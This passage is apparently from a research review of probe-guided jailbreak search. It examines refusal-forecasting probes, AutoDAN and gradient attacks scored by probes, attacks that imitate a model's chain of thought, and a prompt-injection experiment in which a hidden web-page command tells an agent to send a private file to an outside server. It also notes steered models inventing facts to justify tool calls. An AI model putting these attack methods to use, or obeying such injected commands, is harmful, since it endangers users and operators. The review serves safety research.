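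When the probe was given only part of the reasoning, its forecasts were worse but still useful. Its F1 score rose steadily from about 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end. Chan and colleagues estimated that forecasts became reliable about halfway through the chain.

Chan and colleagues also trained separate probes to forecast, from a given sentence, the outcome a given number of sentences later. These did worse than the probe trained on finished reasoning, even though that probe wasn't trained to forecast. They take this as a sign that the outcome is largely settled early. But with enough data, a probe trained to forecast should do at least as well, so the specialized probes may have had too few examples.

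### How often thinking changes the outcome

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) makes the strongest case that reasoning models settle early whether to refuse. It tested Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B on 2,500 harmful prompts, most of them disguised, and several thousand benign prompts that models tend to refuse by mistake. Four classifiers voted on whether each final answer was a refusal.

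A linear probe on the first token of the reasoning predicted whether the model would refuse with an AUC between 0.84 and 0.95, and with 76 to 88 percent accuracy when refusals and answers were weighted equally. The signal was weak through most of the prompt and rose steeply near its end. A classifier given only the first word of the reasoning did little better than chance, so that word alone doesn't explain the probe's accuracy. The prompt's wording still could, and this test didn't check it. Wang and colleagues had shown that a classifier using a prompt's word counts can nearly match a probe on familiar data, and the same check would have been useful here.

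Ri and colleagues then cut each reasoning chain short and had the model answer immediately, eight times per cut. With only the first 20 percent of the reasoning, the eight answers already mostly agreed. They conclude that the rest of the chain mainly continues in the direction set at the start.

This test can miss a change in the model's decision. A chain could lead to eight refusals when cut at 20 percent and eight harmful answers when complete, and agreement would be perfect both times. Making the model answer at once also leaves out any effect of reasoning further, so *Thought Anchors* has the model rewrite the rest of the reasoning.

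A second comparison avoids the problem. Ri and colleagues ran every prompt 32 times with thinking turned off and 32 times with it on, and took the majority outcome in each setting. Depending on the model and the type of prompt, 70 to 97 percent of prompts had the same outcome in both settings. Where thinking changed the outcome, the result was not clearly an improvement. With thinking on, three of the models answered more of both the harmful and the benign requests, and GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both.

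The larger closed models may behave similarly. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that turning reasoning on changed the rate of overt non-compliance by at most 1.5 percentage points in four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3. Many individual prompts could still have switched, though, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the overall rate.

To find where the reasoning appeared to switch between refusing and complying, Ri and colleagues also had three language models label each sentence as leaning toward refusal, toward compliance or neither. Between 15 and 34 percent of chains contained at least one switch. Roughly three quarters of the switches came when at least 95 percent of forced answers already had the same outcome. The few switches that shifted the outcome nearly always shifted it in the direction the text suggested, so reasoning about safety can affect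 the outcome, though it usually doesn't.

### A parallel from tool use

Whether a model will use a tool can also be predicted this early. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) looked at whether a model calls an external tool, such as a weather service, or replies without one. A linear probe predicted the choice before Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B had written any reasoning, with an AUC above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks and above 0.95 in three of the four model-benchmark combinations.

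The forecasts became less accurate about 5 percent of the way into the reasoning and recovered by the end. The forecast made before the reasoning agreed with the one made at the end more than 80 percent of the time. Ri and colleagues saw a similar pattern in refusals, with the activations for refused and answered requests far apart at the first token, closer together through the middle of the reasoning, and far apart again at the end.

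Esakkiraja and colleagues also tested whether the early signal influences the model's choice. Pushing the activations along the direction that separated the two choices changed the model's choice in 7 to 79 percent of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. Pushing along a direction from an unrelated task changed no choices. When the push made a model call a tool it had no good reason to call, the model often invented facts in its reasoning to justify the call.

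Many of these choices are easy, however. In one of the benchmarks, the prompt lists either a suitable tool or only irrelevant ones, and a probe that detects this difference will predict most of the outcomes.

### Which prompts depend on the reasoning

The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies looked at different prompts. Ri and colleagues averaged over thousands of prompts, while Yamaguchi and colleagues resampled only those whose outcome depended on the chain. For GPT-OSS-20B, which appears in both studies, Ri and colleagues found that outcomes settle early on most prompts, and Yamaguchi and colleagues found that they settle gradually on the selected ones. Both can be true if the selected kind is rare. The model's mean spread of 0.045 implies that it is, since at most about one prompt in ten can then have a spread of 0.43 or more. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with a mean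 of 0.212, the limit is about half.

*Reasoning Theater* (2026) found the same division in exam questions. A probe could read the answers to easier questions near the start of the reasoning, but the model had to reason through the harder ones. For a well-trained model, plainly harmful requests are easy in this sense and borderline ones are hard. The model may refuse a borderline request in one run and comply in another.

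As a jailbreak search moves from refused prompts toward answered ones, it is likely to pass through prompts for which refusal depends on the chain of thought. For these, a prompt probe can at best give the odds of refusal. A single test run is also weak evidence, because a prompt that fails once may work the next time, so an attack success rate for a reasoning model is hard to interpret without the number of attempts per prompt. The probe's early signal may still be good enough to rank candidates, since most of the harmful prompts that Ri and colleagues used were disguised. But those prompts came from a fixed collection and were not selected for their effect on the probe.

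A monitor that watches a model for its operator has an easier task, because it needs to forecast only the chain the model is writing and can read the activations as the chain grows. If the outcome settles early, the monitor can step in before the model has done much computation. But it has to keep reading to catch the most important cases, which look like refusals at the first token and end in harmful answers. The evidence on when to look is mixed. Forecasts improved steadily as the reasoning went on in the models that Chan and colleagues tested, but the valley in the other two studies suggests that, for some models, a reading taken partway through could be worse than one taken at the start.

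## Does a probe make jailbreak search faster?

A probe can make the scoring step of a jailbreak search much faster, but scoring is only part of the search. In the most direct test, by Collu and colleagues, a probe cut scoring time by almost three quarters on the largest model they tested, but the average time to attack one request fell by only about 13 percent. Their data vary too much to show that this smaller reduction is real.

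### The experiment

Collu and colleagues compared ordinary AutoDAN with their own version, which replaces the usual score with a probe's predicted probability of refusal. Both versions start with the same handwritten jailbreak text wrapped around the harmful request and produce candidates by rewording that text. The search ends when GPT-5-mini judges a response harmful or after a maximum number of rounds.

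The team attacked 100 requests with each version. On any one model, both versions had the same number of candidates per round. The team also tried the starting text alone, with no search. These are the results for the linear probes, with each probe's accuracy on ordinary test prompts alongside:

| Model | Scorer | Probe accuracy | Requests jailbroken | Scoring time per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
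| Llama-3.2-3B | None (starting text only) | – | 34% | – |
| | AutoDAN's own | – | 100% | 0.69 s |
| | Probe, layer 1 | 88.9% | 96% | 0.32 s |
| | Probe, layer 2 | 89.9% | 99% | 0.33 s |
| | Probe, layer 10 | 99.3% | 96% | 0.51 s |
| | Probe, layer 14 | 99.0% | 92% | 0.58 s |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | None (starting text only) | – | 4% | – |
| | AutoDAN's own | – | 87% | 0.80 s |
| | Probe, layer 1 | 89.0% | 93% | 0.32 s |
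| | Probe, layer 2 | 90.3% | 92% | 0.31 s |
| | Probe, layer 10 | 97.3% | 84% | 0.48 s |
| | Probe, layer 17 | 99.2% | 87% | 0.49 s |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | None (starting text only) | – | 0% | – |
| | AutoDAN's own | – | 89% | 17.44 s |
| | Probe, layer 1 | 88.2% | 32% | 1.77 s |
| | Probe, layer 10 | 96.7% | 82% | 4.79 s |
| | Probe, layer 32 | 99.5% | 73% | 8.18 s |

The scoring time includes both producing and ranking the candidates, which limits how much time a probe can save. On the 27B model, the layer-10 probe uses 16 percent of the layers but takes 27 percent of the time. On the two small models, scoring still takes about 0.3 seconds even when the probe reads the first layer, so no probe could cut the time by much more than half.

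On the 27B model, search jailbroke 82 of 100 requests with the layer-10 probe and 89 of 100 with the ordinary scorer. The margin of error on that seven-point gap is about ten points, so the difference could be due to chance. With the layer-1 probe, the success rate was 32 percent, and that gap is far larger than the margin of error. Small neural network probes did about as well as the linear ones, with success rates of 28 percent at layer 1, 79 percent at layer 10 and 82 percent at layer 29.

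The paper reports a time saving of 60 to 72 percent at layer 10 of this model, but the lower figure looks like a mistake. That figure comes from the neural network probe, for which the main results list 7.05 seconds at both layer 10 and layer 29. The appendix gives 4.33 seconds for layer 10, which fits the total run times better and would make the saving 75 percent.

The success rates are probably a little too high, because the model wrote only the beginning of each response and the judge could count it as a success if it was heading toward harmful information. The 27B model also writes reasoning before it answers, which leaves less room for the answer itself. But these conditions were the same for every scorer, so they matter less when comparing scorers.

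### From scoring time to total time

The scoring times leave out the time the model then takes to write its responses and the judge takes to read them. Collu and colleagues report the number of rounds and the total time in an appendix. For the 27B model, dividing the total time by the number of rounds gives the length of a whole round. Dividing the total time by the success rate gives the time per successful jailbreak, including time spent on requests where the search failed.

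| Scorer (27B model) | Rounds per request | Total time per request | Time per whole round | Time per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN's own | 19.6 | 868 s | 44 s | 975 s |
| Probe, layer 1 | 42.0 | 1,176 s | 28 s | 3,676 s |
| Probe, layer 10 | 23.3 | 754 s | 32 s | 920 s |
| Probe, layer 32 | 28.6 | 1,000 s | 35 s | 1,370 s |

With the ordinary scorer, a round takes 44 seconds, including 17 for scoring. The other 27 seconds or so don't depend on the scorer, so even a scorer that took no time would shorten the round by only 39 percent.

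The layer-10 probe shortens each round by 27 percent, but the search needs 19 percent more rounds, so the total time falls by only 13 percent. The search also succeeds slightly less often, which reduces the saving to about 6 percent per successful jailbreak. Scoring is by far the fastest with the layer-1 probe, but the search takes nearly four times as long per success as the ordinary search because it spends most of its rounds on requests it never jailbreaks.

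Even the 13 percent could be due to chance. The search succeeds on some requests in a round or two and runs to the limit on others, so the standard deviations are large, at 722 seconds for the ordinary search and 534 for the layer-10 probe. If we treat the two sets of runs as independent, the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about 290 seconds faster with the probe to 60 seconds slower. A request-by-request comparison might have narrowed this interval, since a request that is hard for one version is probably hard for the other, but the paper doesn't give one. Collu and colleagues acknowledge that the variation rules out firm conclusions about speed, and say they aimed to show that the probe doesn't make the search worse.

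They also report averages over successful attacks only, which look better for the probe, at 571 seconds against 701 for the ordinary search. But leaving out failures favors whichever method fails on the slow requests. The ordinary search jailbroke seven more requests than the probe version, and if those took a long time, they raised its average.

On the small models, scoring takes up only about 13 percent of a round, so halving scoring time saves little. On Llama, every probe version was slower than the ordinary search, averaging between 45 and 69 seconds compared with 43. On the 4B Qwen model, searches with the layer-1 probes were faster, averaging about 85 seconds compared with 139 for the ordinary search. Most of that saving came from needing fewer rounds, which would be good evidence for the probe if its predictions were the reason.

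### Choosing the prompts most likely to fail

A search can succeed even with a useless scorer. It tries many rewordings, and the model picks its words partly at random, so enough attempts will sometimes produce a harmful answer. Collu and colleagues tested for this by reversing the score, so that the search kept the candidates the probe rated most likely to be refused. If the probe's predictions had been guiding the search, success should have fallen sharply.

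| Model | Probe | Success, normal score | Success, reversed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Linear, layer 1 | 96% | 96% |
| | Linear, layer 10 | 96% | 96% |
| | Linear, layer 14 | 92% | 99% |
| | Neural network, layer 1 | 96% | 95% |
| | Neural network, layer 11 | 94% | 96% |
| | Neural network, layer 14 | 95% | 90% |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | Linear, layer 1 | 93% | 92% |
| | Linear, layer 17 | 87% | 89% |
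| | Neural network, layer 1 | 96% | 89% |
| | Neural network, layer 17 | 82% | 89% |

The probe's guidance didn't improve the search. No pair differs by more than seven points, and the reversed searches did slightly better on average. The paper says the gaps on Llama are at most five points, but its results show a seven-point gap for the linear probe at layer 14, with the reversed search ahead. On these two models, rewording and repetition seem to account for nearly all of the search's success, and Collu and colleagues draw much the same conclusion.

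Success rates are an insensitive measure of whether a scorer guides the search when almost every request eventually succeeds. A good scorer might still reduce the number of rounds needed. Round counts from the reversed runs would show whether it does, but the paper reports only those runs' success rates.

The 27B model is a better test, because the starting text never worked on it and the choice of probe made a large difference. But the team did not run the reversed search on it. They say the cost of renting hardware kept them from testing everything on this model. At the speeds they report, another 100 requests would have taken roughly a day.

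Without that control, the evidence that guidance helps on the 27B model is the difference between 32 percent at layer 1 and 82 percent at layer 10. Collu and colleagues take this to mean that the layer-10 probe provides useful guidance and the layer-1 probe doesn't. That is plausible, but it assumes that an unguided search would do about as badly as one using the layer-1 probe.

Picking candidates at random might do much better. If it jailbroke 80 percent of requests, the layer-10 probe would add nothing, and the layer-1 probe would be doing harm by steering the search toward poor candidates. A probe that responds mostly to vocabulary could do that, for instance by rewarding tamer words that don't affect whether the model refuses. The layer-1 probes caused no such harm on the small models, which counts against this explanation, though almost anything works on those models.

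The experiment shows that a search can use a layer-10 probe instead of the full model to score candidates and still succeed about as often. It doesn't show that the probe's forecasts cause that success. If reversing the layer-10 probe's scores lowered the search's success rate to 30 percent, that would be strong evidence that they do. Comparison with a search that selects candidates at random would show how much the forecasts add.

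### An audit with a random control

*Value Probes* (Jao and Lampinen, 2026) includes a comparison with random selection, which the 27B test lacked. Jao and Lampinen were looking for misbehavior such as sycophancy and blackmail, not answers to forbidden requests, so their results don't measure jailbreaking. But their search has a similar structure.

In Jao and Lampinen's audits, one language model talks to the model under test and tries to bring out a given behavior. At each turn it proposes several ways to continue, the tested model replies to each, and the search keeps the most promising conversations. Jao and Lampinen compared four ways of choosing them: at random, by asking Claude Opus 4.8 for a forecast, and with two versions of a linear probe. A judge then scored every turn from 0 to 1 for the target behavior, and each audit's result was its highest score.

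The probe forecasts how the rest of the conversation will go. For a conversation with one continuation at each turn, its training target is

value of this turn = judge's score for this turn + 0.9 × value of the next turn

If three turns score 0, 0.1 and 0.8, the last has a value of 0.8, the middle one has a value of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82, and the first has a value of 0 + 0.9 × 0.82 = 0.74. The first turn looks harmless by itself but gets a high value because of the turns that followed it. When a turn has several continuations, one version of the probe uses their average value and the other uses the highest. The two versions performed about equally well on the larger models.

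The audits covered 18 behaviors on Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. On the 12B and 27B models, random selection averaged 0.72, and the probes reached 0.79 to 0.81. Across all three sizes, the probes improved on random selection by 0.06 to 0.10, and each gain was statistically significant.

Probe-guided search showed gains of 0.22 to 0.34 over Petri, a standard auditing tool given the same token budget. Selecting conversations at random produced most of that improvement, so keeping several conversations going helped more than using the probe to choose among them. Without the random runs, all of the improvement would have seemed to come from the probe. The 27B jailbreak results could be misread in the same way.

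The training data may explain why these probes beat chance. Jao and Lampinen trained them on conversations from earlier audits, labeled with what happened in each, and the probes then ranked more conversations of the same kind. The refusal probes were trained on plain requests and everyday instructions but then ranked rewordings of a long jailbreak text.

The earlier audits could be of a different model. Jao and Lampinen took conversations from audits of the 4B model, ran the text through a larger model, and trained a probe on the larger model's activations. On the 12B and 27B models, this worked as well as training on audits of those models. On the newer Gemma 4 31B, it averaged 0.79, against 0.68 for random selection. This helps with a well-behaved model, which produces too few examples of misbehavior to train on.

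This probe, though, saves time by replacing forecasts from Claude Opus 4.8, which would take 288 calls per audit. The tested model still has to answer every candidate in full, because the probe reads activations from its reply as well as from the message before it. The probes stayed within 0.05 of the much more expensive Claude scorer at every size. In AutoDAN, the ordinary scorer already takes fairly little time compared with generating and judging the responses, so a probe would save less.

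### Accuracy and usefulness

Collu and colleagues first planned to place the probe at the layer where it was most accurate. On the 27B model, this was layer 32 of the layers they considered, at 99.5 percent. The layer-10 probe was less accurate, at 96.7 percent, but the search that used it jailbroke more requests and took less time. They conclude that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how useful it is in a search.

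The conclusion is probably right, but this comparison is weak evidence for it. The gap between 82 and 73 percent is within the margin of error, and the neural network probes showed a small difference in the other direction. On the small models, less accurate probes often did better, but reversing the score there made no difference, so we can learn little about guidance from those results. Layer 10's clearest advantage is that it takes less compute. The team tried only four of the 64 layers on this model, so another layer could easily be better.

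A stronger reason to distrust accuracy is that it measures how well a probe sorts harmful requests from ordinary ones, while jailbreak search needs the probe to rank versions of a single request. A probe that improves from 96.7 to 99.5 percent gets about 43 more of 1,500 test prompts right, but its ranking might not improve at all.

A more informative test would be to collect many candidates for one request, have the model answer each several times, and check whether the probe's ranking matches how often the model complies. Repeating this for a few dozen requests would show whether a probe can guide a search before anyone runs the search. Collu and colleagues don't report such a test, so it's hard to tell whether the layer-1 probe failed on the 27B model because it ranked candidates badly or because of something else in the search.

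Activations can be scored without a classifier. *LatentBreak* (Mura, Piras and colleagues, 2025) ranks candidates by how close their activations are to those of harmless prompts.

### Part of a model as a stand-in for the whole

In *Targeting Alignment*, Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues (2025) found a much larger saving with another kind of search. They start from the idea that safety training creates something like a classifier inside the model that determines whether the model refuses or complies. To approximate this classifier, they take the model's layers up to some depth and add a linear probe on top. They attack this stand-in, then try the resulting prompts on the whole model.

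The probe's labels come from what the model did, including its mistakes, because the aim is to imitate the model. The team tested four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Gemma, Granite and Qwen2.5. The prompts came from AdvBench, with a harmless counterpart added for each harmful request, and from a sample of OR-Bench, a collection designed to provoke unnecessary refusals.

On ordinary prompts, the stand-ins for all four models had F1 scores above 0.8 with only 20 percent of the model's layers. They needed more layers when the prompts came from a different source. The Gemma stand-in reached an F1 score of 0.9 with 20 percent of the layers on prompts from its own dataset, but needed 50 percent on the other dataset.

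Jailbreak prompts were even harder to classify. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues took prompts that had already got past the whole model and checked whether the stand-ins also classed them as prompts the model would answer. The results generally settled only once a stand-in included at least half the layers. For Llama 2, only stand-ins with more than half the layers recognized over 90 percent of the jailbreaks. Choosing the depth by agreement on ordinary prompts would have produced a stand-in with far too few layers. This is better evidence than the 27B comparison that accuracy on plain requests can mislead, because it comes from testing the classifiers directly on jailbreaks.

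The attack was gradient-based. It succeeded on 22 percent of the AdvBench requests when run directly against the full Llama 2. Prompts made by attacking a stand-in with half the layers succeeded on the full model 70 percent of the time. The direct attack took an average of 840 seconds and 31 gigabytes of graphics memory per prompt, and using half the model cut both by about half. If those averages hold for Llama 2, each success takes about 3,800 seconds with the direct attack and 600 with the stand-in.

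That is a sixfold reduction, compared with about 6 percent for the probe-guided AutoDAN search. Part of the difference arises because the gradient attack spends most of its computation scoring candidates, so halving the computation for that step nearly halves the total. A larger part comes from the higher success rate, which Noirot Ferrand and colleagues attribute to the goal of the search. The direct attack pushes the model toward one particular opening sentence, while the attack on the stand-in can use any change that moves the prompt out of the refusal class.

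But Llama 2 is the most favorable case. The direct attack already succeeded on 88 to 94 percent of requests for Granite and Qwen2.5, and on 62 to 67 percent for Gemma. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues report that the success rate of attacks on stand-ins peaked above 70 percent for three of the four models, when the stand-ins used around 60 percent of the layers. That would be a clear gain on Llama 2 and perhaps a small one on Gemma, but the other two had little room for improvement. Using more layers did not help. The researchers suggest that later layers add information unrelated to safety, which the attack can exploit without changing whether the model refuses.

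The method of counting successes may also favor the stand-in. A small classifier sorted the responses into refusals and non-refusals, and every non-refusal to a harmful request counted as a success, even if it contained nothing harmful. An attack that only has to make a prompt look acceptable could do so by obscuring the request, and the model might then answer a harmless question instead. The direct attack is less exposed to this problem because it pushes the model to begin answering the original request. Judging the responses for harmful content, as in the AutoDAN experiment, would show how much of the rise from 22 to 70 percent is real.

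## Can a probe tell which persuasive reasoning will succeed?

Resampling showed that the first sentence of a reasoning model's chain of thought can determine whether it refuses. An attacker's text might have the same effect if the model treats it as its own reasoning. A probe that measures how much the model treats the text this way could rank candidate prompts, perhaps better than a refusal probe.

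In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) built a probe of this kind. Their attack adds a passage to a harmful request. The passage imitates the model's chain of thought and concludes that answering is allowed. The probe's scores are closely related to whether an attempt succeeds, but much of that relation probably comes from comparing imitations with reworded versions of them. A search would have to compare imitations with one another, and the evidence that the probe can do this is much weaker.

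### What a role probe measures

A chat model receives a conversation as a single stream of text. Markers divide the text into roles: the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's messages, the model's chain of thought, its answers, and the output of tools, such as web pages. Developers train the model to give these roles different authority. For example, it should follow a user's instructions but treat a web page only as information. Ye and colleagues use the term "role confusion" for cases where the model's activations represent text as belonging to a different role from the one its markers assign.

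Ye and colleagues trained the probe on 250 passages of ordinary web text, each placed under all five labels. The words are the same in every copy, so the probe can learn only how the label changes the activations. The team also added filler text to keep a passage's position from revealing its role. A probe trained on real conversations would be a poor measure because labels and style nearly always agree there, so it might learn only what each role usually sounds like.

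The probe is linear, like the refusal probes, but has five possible outputs. For each role r it computes a total s(r) = w(r)·h + b(r), and then converts the totals to probabilities:

P(r) = e^s(r) / (sum of e^s over all five roles)

The paper calls the probability for the chain of thought "CoTness", but we will call it the reasoning score. It estimates how likely the model is to represent a token as its own reasoning. If the total is 2 for the chain of thought and 0 for each of the other four roles, the reasoning score is 7.39 / (7.39 + 4) = 0.65. A passage's score is the average over its tokens. The user score works the same way.

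The probe learned from web text, but it also recognizes roles in conversations. In a chat about gardening with GPT-OSS-20B, the model's chain of thought had an average reasoning score of 85 percent, and the user's messages had 3 percent. The chain of thought still scored 83 percent when Ye and colleagues removed all the labels, and 85 percent when they labeled the entire conversation as user text. Across four open models, user messages relabeled as tool output kept user scores of 76 to 88 percent.

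Style and labels both shift the activations along the direction the probe measures, and style shifts them further. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model cannot distinguish text that sounds like a role from text that has that role. This goes further than the evidence supports, because the model could still distinguish the two along other directions. They make a similar qualification in a footnote.

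### Style and argument

Ye and colleagues tested the attack on 313 harmful requests and six OpenAI models from 2025. Without it, no model answered more than 4 percent of the requests. The attack succeeded on more than 80 percent of requests for three of the models and on 17 to 52 percent for the three GPT-5 models.

The attack's success depended much more on the style of the imitated reasoning than on the quality of its argument. The attack succeeded 60 percent of the time on average when the reasoning justified an answer with facts that plainly had nothing to do with safety, compared with 63 percent when the justification was plausible. When the team had a language model reword each passage in ordinary prose while keeping its argument, success fell from 61 to 10 percent.

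Rewording a whole passage can change things other than its style, such as how confident it sounds. The team also tried four smaller edits, which lowered the reasoning score from 79 percent to between 42 and 75 percent and the success rate from 61 percent to between 26 and 58 percent. Edits that lowered the score more also tended to lower the success rate more. This is some evidence that the score can rank different ways of writing the same argument by how likely they are to succeed, though only on average. The paper presents these as results for GPT-OSS-20B, but elsewhere it reports a success rate above 80 percent on that model, and 61 percent is also its average across all six models. The success rates may come from all six models and the scores from only one.

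### Predicting success from the score

In their main test of prediction, Ye and colleagues measured the reasoning score of the added passage in 626 attempts on GPT-OSS-20B and grouped the attempts by score. The success rate was 9 percent in the lowest-scoring group and 90 percent in the highest. The score comes from the prompt alone, so it was available before the model wrote anything.

The 626 attempts are the 313 imitations and their reworded versions. The imitations had an average score of 79 percent and the reworded versions 29 percent, so the score largely separates the two kinds of text. This separation alone could produce most of the rise from 9 to 90 percent. Suppose that imitations succeed 80 percent of the time and reworded versions 10 percent, and that a probe detects only which version it is given. Its lowest group would succeed 10 percent of the time and its highest 80 percent,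 with any mixed groups in between. The probe would have an AUC of 0.85 over all the attempts, but only 0.5 among the imitations alone.

A search that proposes only imitations depends on that last figure, which the paper doesn't report. Owain Mogford, who tests AI systems for weaknesses professionally, examined it in a small 2026 replication posted on LessWrong. The main effects reappeared on the same model, but the score largely lost its ability to predict success when he compared texts of the same style. The replication used only 16 harmful requests, and about three quarters of the imitations succeeded, leaving roughly four failures to predict. A sample that small could easily miss a moderate ability to rank imitations.

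Charles Ye, the paper's first author, replied on the forum as charlescye and did not dispute the result. According to Ye, the relation shows only when the score varies a lot, and imitations don't differ enough from one another. This may reconcile the result with the theory, but if good imitations all have similar scores, a search can't use the score to choose which of them to keep.

### The agent experiment

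In a second experiment, an agent, which is a model that acts through tools, was asked to summarize a web page containing a hidden command to send a private file to an outside server. Planting instructions in material that a model reads is called prompt injection. Ye and colleagues kept the command the same and, instead of contrasting two versions, surrounded it with 212 different pieces of text, some of which claimed that the command came from the user. They measured the user score only on the words of the command. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack's success rate rose from 2 percent in the group with the lowest user scores to 70 percent in the group with the highest.

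Here too, the probe might only have been recognizing a type of text, in this case wrappers that claim to come from the user. Those wrappers made up 24 percent of the total and all of the top 5 percent by score. Ye and colleagues therefore fitted a model that predicts success from the score and the claimed role together:

log-odds of success = −2.16 + 6.01 × user score + 0.84 if the wrapper claims the user role − 0.64 if it claims the tool role

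For a wrapper that claims the user role, this gives a 33 percent chance of success at a score of 0.1 and 62 percent at a score of 0.3. The score therefore helps predict success even among wrappers that claim the same role. The standard error of 1.30 on the score's coefficient accounts for many attempts sharing a wrapper, so the relation is unlikely to be due to chance. This is the best evidence in the paper that the score could rank candidates of the same general kind, though it comes from one model and one command.

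Ye and colleagues also ran a smaller test that didn't involve an attack. In 160 prompts, the system prompt and the user gave conflicting instructions, and they used the ratio of the system score to the user score to predict which one GPT-OSS-20B would follow. The AUC was 0.74, compared with 0.59 for a prediction from the text's length. This useful but modest result may be closer to what a role probe can do when nobody has varied the text to produce large differences in the probe's score.

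### Does the score measure a cause?

If text that raises the score also tends to raise success, a search can use the score whether or not the score measures a cause of success. But a search can also exploit the score's errors, as it can with a refusal probe. This risk is smaller if the score closely tracks something the model relies on.

Mogford tested this by changing the activations without changing the text. Pushing them along the probe's reasoning direction hardly changed the success rate. That could mean the model doesn't use this direction, but the method may also have been too weak to change behavior at all, since pushing along a direction computed from successful and refused attempts had little effect either. Replacing the activations of an imitation with those of its reworded version cut success from 75 to 25 percent, but a random change of the same size cut it just as much. Mogford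 concluded that neither test settles the question. About 95 percent of the difference in activations between imitations and reworded versions lay outside the directions the probe uses, so style could affect success in ways the score doesn't measure.

In reply, charlescye agreed that the probe's direction is a downstream measurement and not the cause. Ye's argument for causation relies on the agent experiment, where the command never changed. The wrapper changed both the score and the outcome, and Ye argues that anything able to do both in this way must be the perceived role or a part of it. But the wrapper might raise the user score and separately make the command stand out from the rest of the page, and the second effect could be what changes the outcome.

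Later steering results favor Ye's view of the agent attack. The steering vector was the command's average activations when it claimed to come from the user, minus its average activations when it claimed to come from a tool. Adding this vector raised the attack's success rate on GPT-OSS-20B from almost zero to nearly 80 percent, and steering the other way brought it down to almost zero. This suggests that perceived role affects whether the agent obeys, at least for commands posing as the user's. The results don't show that it has the same effect for imitated reasoning.

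### What would show that the score speeds up a search

Ye and colleagues varied the text and measured the score, but did not use the score to choose text. Searching for better imitations would gain little on GPT-OSS-20B, because an attack that works more than 80 percent of the time needs fewer than 1.25 attempts per success on average. The GPT-5 models leave more room for improvement, but outsiders can't read their activations.

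A ranking test like the one suggested for refusal probes would also work here, on an open model where imitations usually fail. The candidates for each request would be imitations that all reach the same conclusion. If the score ranked them well, the next step would be to compare searches that use the same proposer and budget but choose candidates by the score, by the reversed score or at random. The score would speed up the search only if it took less total computing time per success than random choice.

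A fourth search should choose candidates by word counts alone, because style has such a large effect on the reasoning score.

The imitations must all reach the same conclusion because the score measures who seems to be speaking, not what they say. A passage that reasons toward a refusal could score just as highly. In one of the paper's examples, the model's genuine reasoning about a plain harmful request averaged 75 percent, and the model refuses nearly all such requests. The score is also easy to push too high. Without being selected for it, the imitations already scored 79 percent, compared with 68 percent for genuine reasoning.

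The score may be more useful for attacks on agents. Fully testing one candidate requires the agent to go through several rounds of reasoning and tool use, while computing the score takes one pass through about half the model's layers. The score would still have to outperform a search that only tracks which wrappers have worked before.

A probe may also predict success better if it is trained on attack outcomes directly. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) describes a study called *BASIS* that trained one probe to detect injected instructions and another on whether the attack had worked. The first detected injections perfectly, but its AUC for predicting which ones would succeed was only 0.71, compared with 0.95 for the second. A role probe isn't trained on attack outcomes, which makes its results in the agent experiment more impressive but probably limits how well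 it can predict success.

### Comparing the label with the score

The same measurement could help a defender. The operator's software inserts the role labels, so the operator knows the true source of every passage. If a passage from a web page has a high user or reasoning score, the software could flag the mismatch and stop the model before it writes anything. Ye and colleagues list this as an open question.

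The average scores suggest there is a signal to detect. Imitated reasoning inside a user's message scored 79 percent as reasoning and only 3 percent as user text. When the attack came through a web page, the imitated reasoning scored 84 percent as reasoning and 11 percent as tool output. The hidden command was less distinct, scoring 51 percent as user text and 33 percent as tool output.

However, false alarms are likely to be a problem. The relabeling test used ordinary user messages, and they kept user scores of at least 76 percent when labeled as tool output. Agents constantly read emails, forum posts and chat logs, which contain the same kind of writing. A detector that looked only for a mismatch would flag much of this harmless material. It would also need to look for another sign of an attack, such as a request for an action unrelated to the user's task.

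Gupta and Tembey ran the closest test so far, comparing 2,000 injection attempts with 1,000 harmless inputs on each of two newer open models. Their role probe had an AUC of 0.71 on a Qwen model and 0.77 on a Gemma model, while the best of the other four methods reached 0.84 and 0.94. The probe detected successful attacks better than failed ones, with AUCs of 0.82 and 0.80 compared with 0.63 and 0.76. Gupta and Tembey caution that differences in wording, length or type of attack could also explain this.

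Their probe measured how much the injected text resembled a system prompt. This may have made it a weaker detector, because Ye and colleagues found that on GPT-OSS-20B the system score depends mostly on how early a passage appears. A correctly labeled system prompt placed 100 tokens into the text scored only 5 percent. Scores for the user and reasoning roles might work better, but the study didn't test them.

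An attacker could try to avoid detection by making the imitation less obvious. In the comparison with reworded text, lowering the score also lowered success from 61 to 10 percent. But if the score doesn't predict success among imitations, as Mogford's small sample suggests, an attacker could pick the imitations with the lowest scores with little loss of success. The defense and the search therefore both depend on how the score relates to success among imitations, which remains unmeasured.

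Changes in training could also weaken the relation. Ye, writing as charlescye, suspects that heavy training against attacks makes models rely less on their own chain of thought. In such a model, a high reasoning score would be a weaker predictor of whether the attack will work. Comparing labels with scores would probably also miss attacks that don't depend on a false role, since *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found that long harmless reasoning weakens a model's internal refusal signal even when the model writes that reasoning itself.

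## Do attacks found on an open model work on a closed one?

A probe works only on the model it was trained on, so an attacker who uses one to find a jailbreak can take only the prompt to another model. Collu and colleagues note that even models that represent similar concepts can arrange their activations differently. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) concludes more generally that attacks on a model's internal representations fail on other models, while attacks on the input can succeed.

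Published transfer rates for prompts run from zero to more than 90 percent, and much of that spread comes from differences between the tests.

### The claim of universal transfer

In 2023, Zou and colleagues introduced the gradient-based attack described earlier, which appends a string of tokens to a harmful request. They reported that strings found on small open models also worked on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models. Many researchers took this to mean that such strings work on nearly any model.

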